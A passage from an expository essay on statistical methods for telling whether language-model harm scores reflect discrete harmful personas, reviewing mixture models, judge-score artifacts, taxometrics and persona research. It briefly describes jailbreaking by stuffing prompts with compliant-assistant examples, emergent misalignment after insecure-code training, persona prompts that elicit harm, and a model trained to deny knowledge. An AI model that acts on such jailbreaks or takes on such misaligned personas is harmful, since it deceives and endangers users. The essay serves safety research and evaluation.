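One remedy is to let each group be skewed. The skew-t distribution, which Guerra-Peña and colleagues tested, builds a score from three parts:

Y = μ + δ|U₀| + U₁

Here μ sets the location, and U₀ and U₁ follow t distributions, which are bell curves with heavier tails than the normal. Because |U₀| is never negative, a positive δ stretches the distribution to the right and a negative one to the left. With δ = 0, the group follows an ordinary t distribution, which becomes normal if its tails are as light as a normal curve's.

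With the most skewed data and 3,200 people, BIC wrongly selected two classes in 100% of samples using normal components and in 99% using t components, which have heavy tails but no skew. The rate fell to 47% with skew-normal components, which have skew but light tails, and to zero with skew-t components.

These components are slow to fit, and the fit sometimes fails. For samples of 3,200, fitting two skew-t classes took about 5 to 10.5 hours for each set of 500 samples, compared with 1 to 4.5 hours for normal classes. The skew-t fit reached a solution in 81% to 98% of samples, depending on the condition. In their worst conditions, the skew-normal fit reached one in only 53% of samples and the t fit in only 7%.

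Choosing among the families is difficult too. In both skewed conditions with 3,200 people, a model with two t classes had the lowest average BIC of any model. An analyst who fitted every family and kept the lowest score would have concluded that there were two symmetric groups, when there was one skewed group. The number of classes also varied by family in real data on the reading scores of 3,856 children. BIC was lowest for four classes with skew-t components, five with normal components, and six with either of the other two.

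Every simulated population in that study had only one group, so the zero error rate doesn't show that skew-t components can find real groups. A method that always reported one group would have had the same error rate. A flexible component can absorb a real group. Suppose that a fifth of conversations belong to a harmful mode whose scores average two standard deviations above the rest, and that scores in both groups are normally distributed. The combined distribution has one peak and a mild skewness of 0.37, and a single skew-normal curve matches it closely. With 1,000 conversations, BIC would usually be lower for a model with one skewed group than for the correct model with two normal groups. An analyst who reduces the risk of inventing a persona must therefore accept a higher risk of missing one.

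Newman (2025), in *Mixture models for data with unknown distributions*, goes further and lets each group have almost any shape. He builds each group's distribution from a fixed set of simple curves, such as seven overlapping humps spread across the range, and estimates how much of each curve the group needs. A single group can then have two peaks. In Newman's example of a basket of fruit, apples are red or green but rarely any color in between, so a mixture of normally distributed groups might count them as two fruits. Similarly, a model with a single persona might have two typical response lengths because it answers some requests at length and refuses others in one line.

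With this freedom, a single measurement is no longer enough. Newman points out that with one variable, no data can distinguish a group made of several simple curves from several groups made of one curve each. More variables make the groups identifiable because different fruits differ in color, weight and acidity, while red and green apples differ only in color. The method assumes that the variables are independent within each group, so it needs several separate measurements per conversation, preferably from branched copies of the same opening. Newman gives two ways to fit the model. The faster one requires the analyst to specify the number of groups, while the slower one estimates that number along with everything else.

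Transforming the scores is the easiest remedy, but it may not reduce the number of groups. *Identifying typical trajectories in longitudinal data* fitted growth mixture models to body mass index, which is skewed, and then to its logarithm. Taking logarithms made the one-class model fit much better, but four classes still fitted best. The largest class followed a very similar path on both scales, although its share fell from 88% to 75%. The smaller classes changed, and a new one appeared for people who began with moderate values.

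A transformation can also hide real groups. Replacing each score with the normal value at the same percentile turns any continuous distribution into an exact normal curve, even one that comes from two real groups. A transformation that makes the scores look normal is therefore no evidence that there is only one group. The reason for using a scale has to come from outside the data. For example, word counts suit a logarithmic scale if a model tends to lengthen its answers by a percentage instead of a fixed number of words.

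### Ceilings and favorite numbers in judge scores

No transformation can separate tied scores, because equal scores stay equal on any scale. Ties are very common when a judge model does the scoring. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026), GPT-5-mini scored the same answers on many numerical scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. Many of those answers may have deserved it, but the ties still cause a problem when fitting a mixture of normal distributions. Unless the software sets a minimum spread, it can always improve the fit by centering one component at 5 and shrinking its spread toward zero, which creates an apparent group at the top score.

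How much scores bunch together, and where, depends on the judge. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored the same solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used a broad part of the scale, while two Qwen3 models mostly gave scores near 10. The judges in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) often gave the better of two responses a score above 8 out of 10 and the worse one only slightly less. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which scores instead bunched toward the middle. The same answers could therefore look like one group under one judge and two under another.

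Judges also give particular numbers unusually often. When Kim and colleagues used a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a score of 7.0 in 58.5% of evaluations, apparently because 7 is a round number near the top. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6. When these scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 100, 7.0 becomes 80 and 4.6 becomes 90, whereas the most common score on the 0 to 5 scale becomes 100. After conversion, about four in five evaluations on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than ten points from those made directly on a 0 to 100 scale.

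To check whether groups are real, an analyst can have the judge rescore the same answers on a second scale. Real groups should keep their members, while lumps around the numbers the judge uses most often will move. This test needs a capable judge. Kim and colleagues compared scores on a 0 to 5 scale with scores on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. With Qwen3.7-Plus as the judge, 5.3% of answers moved by more than ten points out of 100, compared with 99.1% with Llama 3.1 8B. Rankings may change less than scores do. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, rewording the judge's instructions shifted the GPT-OSS judges' scores but left the rankings almost the same, with rank correlations above 0.9.

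Telling the judge when to give the maximum score also helps, mainly when answers are clearly right or wrong. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, this instruction reduced the share of large disagreements with the 0 to 5 scale from 65% to 3% for math problems, but only from 97% to 72% for open-ended requests. Harmfulness is usually a matter of judgment, so the result for open-ended requests is probably more relevant to it.

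Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, try to measure a judge's favorite numbers directly. They ask the judge for a random whole number in the scoring range, using ten differently worded prompts, and average the probabilities it gives to each number. An unbiased judge would give them all the same probability. The researchers then correct the judge's raw score for each number, before softmax turns these into probabilities:

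corrected score = raw score + λ × ln(equal probability / measured probability)

The correction lowers the probability of numbers the judge is biased toward and raises the probability of those it is biased against, with the strength λ tuned on a separate set of examples. In the version that also describes the evaluation task to the judge, the average rank correlation with human ratings across five judges rose from 0.62 to 0.72 for sentence similarity. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.1 8B. When the judges rated how helpful AI-written answers were, which is closer to rating harm, the correlation rose only from 0.130 to 0.138. Asato and colleagues also found that the bias varied with the judge, the task and the range of scores, so a correction measured in one study can't simply be applied in another.

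An analyst can average all the scores a judge might give, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the most likely one. An answer between 7 and 8 might then score 7.4. This removes many ties and fits the view in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) that a judge's printed score is a coarse reading of a continuous distribution. When the probabilities are unavailable, the analyst can average repeated ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges rated each response ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and at least one rating in five differed from the most common one. The individual ratings are worth keeping too, because an average of 5 could mean that the judge consistently rates an answer near 5 or that it alternates between 2 and 8.

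### Lumps from the scoring rules

A scoring guide can create gaps between scores even when the quality of essays varies smoothly. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) used the official rules for grading essays in the Thai bar examination. The grader picks one of eight tiers, then a score within that tier in half-point steps. The top three tiers run from 5 to 6, 7 to 8, and 9 to 10, so no essay can score 6.5 or 8.5. If a judge used only two tiers and always gave the midpoint, its scores might all be 3.5 or 7.5, and anyone who saw only those scores would conclude that there were two kinds of essay.

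Disagreement about the rules can also produce false groups. The tiers don't specify how to grade an essay that reaches the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law. Two of the three human examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. A histogram of all their scores would have two humps, but these would come from different readings of the rules rather than different kinds of essay. Adding judge models would hide the disagreement without resolving it, because 22 of the 26 that Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested scored in or near the majority's range and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. An analyst should therefore look for groups in each judge's scores before combining them.

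The language of the judge's instructions also affects its scores. On the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini gave English answers the maximum score in 34% of evaluations when its instructions were in English, 22% when they were in Korean and 14% when they were in Chinese. A study that pooled scores from all three could find groups of conversations whose scores differed only because of the language of the judge's instructions.

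### Answer length and refusals

Judge models often favor longer answers regardless of quality, a known problem listed in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*. If answer lengths have a long tail, this bias can skew the scores too. An analyst can check for this by plotting scores against length. If the supposed high-scoring group consists mainly of the longest answers, the analyst can compare answers of similar length to see whether two groups remain.

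Refusals create a different kind of lump. Many assistants decline requests in a few stock sentences, so refusals have nearly the same length and usually the same harm score. If 15% of answers are refusals, a mixture model will probably give them their own component. That component describes something real, but it need not be a separate behavioral mode, because each refusal is a decision about one request, and a model with a single cautious persona may refuse some requests and answer others. It is better to label refusals first, analyze how often they occur in each conversation, and fit the score distribution to the remaining answers.

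### Pooled prompts of unequal difficulty

Suppose we sample each of ten prompts many times. For every prompt, the harm scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Eight of the prompts have an average score of 20 and the other two have an average of 60. The pooled scores have two clear peaks, and a mixture model will correctly find two groups with weights of 80% and 20%. But these are groups of prompts, and conversations that share a prompt don't fall into groups. If the prompts' averages vary more gradually, with many low and a few high, the pooled scores have a long tail instead, and the second group in the mixture model doesn't match even a distinct group of prompts.

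Yes/no scores have the same problem. Suppose the rate of harm varies from prompt to prompt according to the beta distribution used earlier, with parameters 0.6 and 2.4. An analyst who samples each prompt three times, treats the three answers as a unit and fits two groups will again find a "harmful mode" with a weight of 24% and a 55% rate of harm, even though all the variation is between prompts.

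Subtracting each prompt's average score solves the problem in the ten-prompt example, because the remaining differences all follow the same normal curve. It isn't enough when some prompts give more variable scores than others. If half the prompts have a standard deviation of 5 and the other half 15, the pooled differences are symmetric but have an excess kurtosis of 1.9, and such heavy tails can also produce spurious classes. Dividing by each prompt's standard deviation corrects for that. But if a prompt's scores cluster near the top or bottom of the scale, their distribution will still have a different shape from the rest, so it is safer to sample each prompt enough times to look for groups within its own conversations.

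## Separate groups or one continuous trait

When each conversation has several scores, an analyst can fit two statistical models to the same data, one with separate groups and one with a continuous trait, and compare them. Most methods for this come from psychology, where researchers have long disputed whether personality and conditions such as autism come in types or in degrees.

### Why correlations cannot decide

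The standard model of a continuous trait is the factor model. If xⱼ is a conversation's score on question j, then

xⱼ = μⱼ + λⱼθ + εⱼ

Here μⱼ is the average score on question j, and θ is the conversation's position on the hidden trait, or factor. By convention, θ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The loading λⱼ measures how strongly the trait affects the question, and εⱼ is noise that is independent across questions. Scores on questions i and j are related only because both depend on θ, and their covariance is λᵢλⱼ.

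Now suppose there is no trait, and conversations fall into two groups with weights p and 1 − p. Scores are independent within each group, and the groups' averages on question j differ by dⱼ. The covariance of questions i and j is then p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ. If every λⱼ equals √(p(1 − p)) × dⱼ, both models give the same covariance for every pair of questions.

In general, K groups imply the same covariances as K − 1 factors, as Gitta Lubke and Michael Neale reported in 2006. The differences between each group's averages and the overall averages have a weighted sum of zero, so any one of the K differences follows from the rest. The differences therefore point in at most K − 1 independent directions, and one factor for each direction reproduces all the covariances.

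*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes 200 simulated sets of answers to ten questions. The answers were drawn from four unordered classes, yet a single factor fits them perfectly. This can happen when the classes' averages lie along one line. Finding one strong factor in a table of correlations therefore does not show that the trait is continuous.

Yes/no answers have the same problem. In the earlier example, the beta distribution and the two-group mixture that matched it also imply the same correlation between answers.

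### Comparing whole distributions

Separate groups and a continuous trait can produce the same correlations between scores, but the rest of the distribution differs. Suppose a judge model scores four questions in each conversation, and every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5. These correlations could come from a normally distributed trait, or from two equally common groups whose averages are two within-group standard deviations apart on each question. The table shows how far each statistical model's BIC would be above the best model's, on average, if each were fitted to 100 conversations. Scores in every group are normally distributed with the same spread.

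| True structure | One group | Two groups | One factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous trait | 98 | 36 | 0 |
| Two groups | 128 | 0 | 30 |

An analyst who fits all three models would usually choose the correct one. But even when the trait is continuous, adding a second group lowers BIC by 62 points, so an analyst who compares only models with different numbers of groups would report two personas.

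The comparison gets much harder when the groups are closer together. If their averages are only one standard deviation apart on each question, the correlations fall to 0.2, and BIC tends to favor the groups only after a few hundred conversations.

An analyst can also check whether a model with groups fits poorly by comparing the correlations it implies with those in the data. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) finds that when the data fit a single normally distributed factor, a model with two normal groups reproduces the variances but underestimates the covariances. In the example above, the best two-group fit implies correlations of about 0.37 instead of 0.5.

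These comparisons assume that the trait is normally distributed. If it is skewed, the factor model is wrong too, and a model with a second group may fit better because that group covers the long tail, as with the spurious classes described earlier.

### Testing for more than one peak

Another approach is to test for separate peaks without fitting any groups. The most common such test is the dip test, which John and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The dip is

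D = the smallest possible value of max |Fₙ(x) − G(x)|

where G can be the cumulative curve of any distribution with a single peak. D is therefore the distance from the data to the closest single-peaked distribution. To get a p-value, the analyst compares D with its values in samples of the same size from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution is a hard case, because its flat top makes it easy for chance to create a dip, so the test is cautious with bell-shaped data.

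A significant result is evidence that the scores have more than one peak, but it doesn't give the number of components. A single group can have two peaks, like Newman's red and green apples, and so can a continuous trait. For example, if the rate of harm follows a beta distribution with both parameters below 1, it has a peak at each end, but every rate in between also occurs. The peaks are real, but fitting two groups with fixed rates would misdescribe the conversations in the middle.

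Rounding the scores can also make the result significant. Suppose 1,000 scores are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 5. A single-peaked curve can jump at only one value, so it must miss each of the other jumps by at least half the jump's height. This makes D at least 0.083, well above the 5% cut-off of about 0.015 for 1,000 scores. The test would reject a single peak only because of the gaps between whole numbers.

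There may be two groups even when a test finds no second peak. Two groups less than about two standard deviations apart usually share a peak, and small groups are hard to detect at any distance. If a group makes up a fraction w of the underlying distribution and the rest has a single peak, D can't exceed w/2 in that distribution. For a harmful mode that accounts for 1% of conversations, D is therefore at most 0.005, and detecting the mode would take roughly 9,000 conversations even if its scores never overlapped with the others.

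Averaging scores across several questions makes the test more powerful. In the example with four questions, the groups are two standard deviations apart on each question, so a histogram of any one question has a single peak. Averaging the four scores halves the noise within each group, so the groups are then four standard deviations apart and the histogram has two clear peaks. If the trait is continuous, the histogram of the average still has one peak.

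### Taxometric methods

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric methods to determine whether a hidden variable is a category or a continuous dimension. One method, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), needs at least two measurements per person. The researcher sorts people by one measurement, divides them at a cut-off, and calculates how much the average of the other measurement differs between the people above and below it. The researcher then repeats this for many cut-offs. As *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* explains, if there are two real groups, this difference should peak near the cut-off that best separates them. Another method, L-Mode, estimates each person's score on a single factor and checks whether the distribution of scores has two peaks.

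Researchers used to judge the resulting curves by eye. Since 2007, many have used the comparison curve fit index (CCFI), which relies on simulation. The researcher generates artificial data from a categorical model and from a dimensional one, matches both to the real data in other respects, and measures how far the real curve lies from each simulated curve:

CCFI = distance from dimensional curve / (distance from dimensional curve + distance from categorical curve)

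Values above 0.55 favor categories, values below 0.45 favor a dimension, and anything in between is ambiguous.

By this measure, most psychological differences between people are matters of degree. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, collected 317 findings from 183 articles that used the index. About 76% favored a dimension, 17% favored a category and 8% were ambiguous. Six candidate categories, including alcohol use disorder, problem gambling and autism, had mostly categorical findings that researchers had independently replicated. Among 185 findings from studies that didn't use the index, 58% favored categories, but Haslam and colleagues concluded that many of these older categorical findings were spurious.

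These results are about people, and a language model's personas might be organized differently. The lesson about method applies more directly, because one change in how researchers judged their curves coincided with a large drop in the number of categories they found.

Even the index can fail if researchers combine separately recruited samples. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 taxometric analyses of autism, ADHD and related conditions. Of the 31 analyses that evidently or probably combined samples in this way, 20 found a category, compared with 8 of the other 54. All the studies that found autism to be a category distinct from the general population combined samples to at least some extent, which weakens the case for one of the six candidates.

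To measure the effect, Toffalini and colleagues simulated a single, normally distributed trait that affected three scores. They took 1,000 people from the general population and added 1,000 from the top 1% of the trait, as if a clinic had recruited them. The median CCFI over 1,000 simulations was 0.88, which strongly but wrongly supported separate categories. They also fitted mixtures of normal distributions that allowed scores to correlate within each group, and the median BIC was 549 points lower for two groups than for one. When they instead drew all 2,000 people from the general population, BIC was about 30 points lower for one group than for two, while the median CCFI of 0.47 was ambiguous.

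Someone studying a language model could easily make the same mistake. Harmful conversations may be rare, so a researcher might supplement a random sample with a batch that a safety filter has flagged. The filter's threshold would then create a gap in the data, and both methods would probably report a separate harmful mode.

### Four personality types in 1.5 million people

In 2018, Martin Gerlach and colleagues reported four personality types after analyzing questionnaires from more than 1.5 million people. The questionnaires measured the "Big Five" traits that most personality researchers use: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The team fitted mixtures of normal distributions to the scores on all five traits. According to *On "New" Personality Types* (Ones and Wiernik, 2019), the usual criteria gave 13 clusters.

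The team tested all 13 clusters by comparing the density of people at each one with the density in randomized data, which kept the distribution of each trait but removed any relationship between traits. Only four clusters were significantly denser than in the randomized data, two of them fairly consistently in all four datasets and the other two in three. The table gives the average scores that Ones and Wiernik report, in standard deviations from the overall mean.

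| Type | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Average | Within 0.6 of the mean on every trait |
| Role model | Neuroticism −0.70, conscientiousness +0.78, agreeableness +0.62, extraversion +0.52 |
| Reserved | Openness −0.77, neuroticism −0.54 |
| Self-centered | Extraversion +0.70, openness −0.75, agreeableness −0.56, conscientiousness −0.44 |

Comparing the clusters with randomized data was an improvement because it eliminated nine of them. But a cluster can pass this test just because traits are correlated, even if nobody belongs to a type. Suppose that all five traits are normally distributed and that, after reversing neuroticism, every pair has a correlation of 0.3. About 10% of people would then be on the favorable side of the average on all five traits, compared with 3% if the traits were independent. More people would have this combination than in randomized data, although the distribution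 has a single peak at the average. Ones and Wiernik similarly note that some combinations of traits are more common because the traits are correlated.

Another objection is that the types overlap heavily. The center of the role model cluster is only about 1.3 standard deviations from the overall average on the four traits listed. If those traits were uncorrelated and normally distributed, a typical person would be about 1.8 standard deviations from the average, so most people would be further from the average than the cluster's center is.

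In a commentary on *A robust data-driven approach identifies four personality types*, Katahira, Kunisato and colleagues (2020) suggested that skew might explain the types. They generated data on two traits from a single skewed distribution with one peak, then applied the 2018 procedure. The best fit had seven components, and three of them passed the comparison with randomized data. These false types required dependence between the two traits as well as skew, because the randomized data were equally skewed. The real scores were skewed and appeared somewhat dependent, but Katahira and colleagues did not measure how much this contributed to the four types.

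Gerlach, Revelle and Amaral (2019), in *Reply to Katahira et al.*, accepted that skew could produce false clusters but argued that it couldn't explain all of their results. They divided people into 32 groups according to whether each of the five traits was above or below average. Three of the four types each fell clearly into a different group, and those groups were among the five with the largest excess of people over the number expected if each trait were drawn independently from its skewed distribution. This rules out skew alone as the explanation, but not the combination of skew and dependence between traits that Katahira and colleagues had proposed.

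In the reply, Gerlach and colleagues also generated 145,388 points from the skewed distribution and tested whether they could have come from the fitted mixture of seven components. They barely rejected this (p = 0.012). If one skewed group is hard to distinguish from seven normal ones even with that many points, a mixture's good fit to a few thousand conversations is very weak evidence of separate personas.

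Another critique, by Freudenstein and colleagues, found that only 42% of people in one of the datasets belonged to any of the four types. That is compatible with Gerlach and colleagues' reply to Katahira, in which they denied claiming that everyone could or should be classified. Gerlach told Live Science, in *Are These Four Personality Types for Real?*, that the clusters were like lumps in pancake batter and that the types fall along a continuum. On that reading, the finding is that people are somewhat more common in some parts of the continuum, which is a much weaker claim than that people come in four kinds.

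### Reading groups into a flexible curve

A newer study of the Big Five doesn't assume groups or a normal distribution to begin with, but still ends up describing groups. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions*, start from a version of the factor model for yes/no answers. With a single trait, the probability of a "yes" is

P(yes | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − b)))

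where α measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and b sets how high the trait must be for "yes" to become likely. Most software assumes that θ is normally distributed. Cui and colleagues instead use a neural network that turns normal random numbers into almost any continuous distribution, and they estimate this distribution together with the question parameters. In their simulations, the method recovered those parameters better than two standard methods when the true distribution wasn't normal.

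Cui and colleagues then analyzed 8,753 Americans' answers to 50 questions, after reducing the five-point answers to two categories. A test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the traits were normally distributed. They approximated each estimated distribution with two or three normal curves. They interpreted the three curves for conscientiousness as people with low, neutral and high levels, and the three for extraversion as introverted, neutral and extraverted people.

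There is good evidence that the distribution isn't normal, but this doesn't establish that there are separate groups. The neural network produces a continuous distribution, and the groups appear only when the researchers approximate it with normal curves. Any distribution with a broader top or heavier tails than a normal curve would also need more than one normal curve to approximate it. The labels "low, neutral and high" would also fit three parts of a single scale. The estimated shape also depends on the formula above, because a different curve relating the trait to the answers would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. To support the claim of groups, the researchers would have to show that people in the "high" group differ from the rest in ways that their level of the trait doesn't already predict.

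### Training runs that succeed or fail

The case for separate groups is much stronger in machine learning. Researchers had noticed some abilities appearing suddenly as language models get larger, but disagreed about whether the jumps were real or came from all-or-nothing scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data.

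In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 copies at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the copies split into a high-accuracy cluster and a low-accuracy cluster. As model size increased, the most common accuracy jumped suddenly, while the average rose more smoothly because a growing share of copies succeeded.

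If successful copies score 90% and failed ones score zero, the average score rises from 18% to 72% as the share of successes rises from 20% to 80%. When half the copies succeed, the average is 45%, although no copy scores near that. Someone who trained one copy at each model size could see a sudden jump just because the larger copy happened to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the scoring had produced the clusters, since one wrong digit makes a whole sum wrong. They switched to a continuous measure based on the probability the model gives each correct token, and the clusters remained.

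The same split appeared in pretrained language models. The researchers replaced the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model, with random weights, then trained 80 copies on a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The gap between zero and 25% partly reflects the exam's format, but the dip test also rejected a single peak in the continuous measure at the 10% mix (p < 0.001).

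Separate groups can consist of models that learned different rules, as a grammar task shows. The models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. Tests on new sentences then showed which rule each model had learned. With six layers, most of the 80 copies scored 100%, meaning they consistently followed the structural rule, and some scored zero, meaning they consistently followed the word-order rule. With three layers, the copies formed a single group around 70% and did not consistently apply either rule.

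This evidence is better than the evidence for personality types in several ways. Few copies fall between the clusters, the clusters also appear under a different measure, and in the grammar task each one corresponds to a known rule. Loss on the training data had a single smooth peak across copies, so the clusters aren't just a general result of random variation in training. The count of two is less certain because, among some of the MMLU models, the continuous measure revealed further clusters that accuracy had hidden.

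However, these are groups of models, and each copy stays in one group once its training ends. They don't show that a single model switches between modes from one conversation to the next. If a study fine-tunes several copies of a model on harmful data and only some become broadly harmful, their pooled answers could form two clear groups even though every copy behaves consistently. An analyst should therefore look for groups within each copy's answers before attributing several modes to one model.

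## What is known about how models represent personas

Researchers have investigated whether a single model contains several personas by recording its activations (the numbers it computes for each token) while it plays different characters. Much of this work draws on the persona selection model, the theory by Marks and colleagues described in the first section.

### The persona selection model

A network that predicts novels, speeches and forum threads well has to keep track of who is speaking and what that person wants, so pre-training teaches it to simulate real people, fictional characters and AI systems. According to the theory, post-training supplies evidence about one more character, the Assistant, whose lines the network fills in during a chat. Suppose a training example pairs a prompt x with a reply y. Versions of the Assistant that would probably give that reply gain weight, and the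 others lose it, as in Bayes' theorem:

new weight of character c ∝ old weight of c × p(y | x, c)

Post-training thus leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and each conversation narrows it further. For example, people can get around a model's safety training by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues suggest this works because the examples are overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in this conversation complies with everything.

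Much of the evidence comes from training that generalizes in surprising ways. After training on archaic bird names, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, and said there were 38 US states. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves in unrelated ways. This fits the same pattern, because someone who adds security holes to code without being asked is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic. When the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the code is no longer a sign of malice, and the broad misbehavior doesn't appear.

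Other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activations into features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Autoencoders built for a base model usually work well on the post-trained version too. Features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in human characters also make the Assistant sarcastic or secretive when researchers amplify them. Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones, which would bias this evidence toward the theory.

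On LessWrong, a commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results equally well. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have seemed to succeed if the model had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training code inserts vulnerabilities for no apparent reason, and that nobody could have presented a failure of the bird experiment as support. The commenter conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away, but still thought that predictions made in advance would be much stronger evidence. That seems right, and the bird result is better evidence than the insecure code result.

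Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a dice puzzle (heads) and a request to help poison a city's water (tails). It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore affect text outside its own turns, which the simplest form of the theory doesn't predict.

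The router view, one possibility they raise, is especially relevant to separate modes. Post-training might teach the network a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to enact. Suppose the network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the network would have two distinct personas, but Bob would answer every question about the Olympics, so sampling one of those questions repeatedly would show no mixture.

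### A distribution over characters

The theory doesn't imply a finite set of personas. Marks and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming the Assistant is a single, coherent persona, and that both chance and context affect which version appears in a conversation. In mixture terms, they propose a mixing distribution over characters but don't specify its shape. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a short summary of the theory, says that the refinements made in post-training are "roughly within the space of existing personas". That space could be continuous or a set of isolated points.

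Bayes' theorem also doesn't determine whether the personas form a finite list or a smooth spread. A finite list of characters stays finite after the update, and a smooth spread stays smooth, although the spread might narrow into one or more peaks. The same is true when a model infers a persona from the text so far.

Suppose one version of the Assistant complies with 90% of harmful requests and has a weight of 1 in 10,000, while another complies with 1% and has the remaining weight. Alternatively, suppose the compliance rate varies continuously, following a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9. Both assumptions give an initial compliance rate of about 1%, but the rates can differ after the prompt supplies some examples of compliance, as the table shows.

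| Examples in the prompt | Two versions | Continuous trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 2 | 41% | 18% |
| 3 | 89% | 24% |
| 10 | 90% | 51% |

The persona selection model is compatible with either column. Even a sudden jump like the one in the middle column could come from a continuous distribution with two narrow peaks.

### Mapping 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to map the space of characters in three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Another language model helped them list 275 roles, such as analyst, jester, ghost and hive. They wrote five prompts for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model rated each answer as fully, somewhat or not in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over all the words of the fully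 in-character answers and, separately, of the somewhat in-character ones. This gave each role one vector, or two if it had enough answers in both categories.

They analyzed these vectors with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. An activation vector in these models has thousands of dimensions, but 4 to 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The same components accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across 18,777 replies from a collection of real chats. The rest probably reflects the content and wording of the replies.

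The first component was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters lay at one end, and consultants and reviewers at the other. The default Assistant lay beyond nearly all the roles, so Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis that runs from the average of the role vectors to the default Assistant. When they pushed activations away from the Assistant end, the models more often took on a new identity. When Qwen played a debugger, it normally gave its name as Qwen, but after the push it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

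The axis also helps describe how models shift during conversations. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Across 2,750 opening exchanges, distance from the Assistant end correlated loosely (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers to the next question. Direction also matters, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far from the Assistant.

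To limit drift, the researchers used a method they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is a floor. If the position is below τ, the formula raises it to τ; otherwise the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data and applied the cap at 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. On prompts that try to elicit harm by assigning a persona, this cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability.

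Capping shows that position on the axis affects behavior, but it would work equally well whether the activations below the floor formed a separate cluster or the tail of a single smooth distribution.

### What averages hide

The map can't show whether personas are discrete, because the researchers chose the roles. A list with many professions and many monsters but little in between would produce two clusters with a gap, and adding enough intermediate characters would fill it. The map also can't show how often the model plays any of these characters when nobody asks it to.

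The small number of dimensions also doesn't distinguish separate clusters from a continuum, because five tight clusters and a smooth cloud can both span four dimensions. Principal component analysis uses only covariances, and K groups can imply the same covariances as K − 1 continuous factors, as described in the previous section.

Averaging also hides the spread of individual answers. Suppose each role's answers vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 35, and the true averages of two roles differ by 10. The two sets of answers overlap by almost 90%, but the average of 1,200 independent answers has a standard error of only about 1, so the two roles appear as clearly separate points on the map. Averaging can also hide a real difference within a role. If the model played one role in two distinct ways, half the time each, the role's vector would fall midway between them, where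 there might be no answers. Using separate vectors for answers fully and somewhat in character reduces this second problem, but the judge's categories then determine which answers are averaged together.

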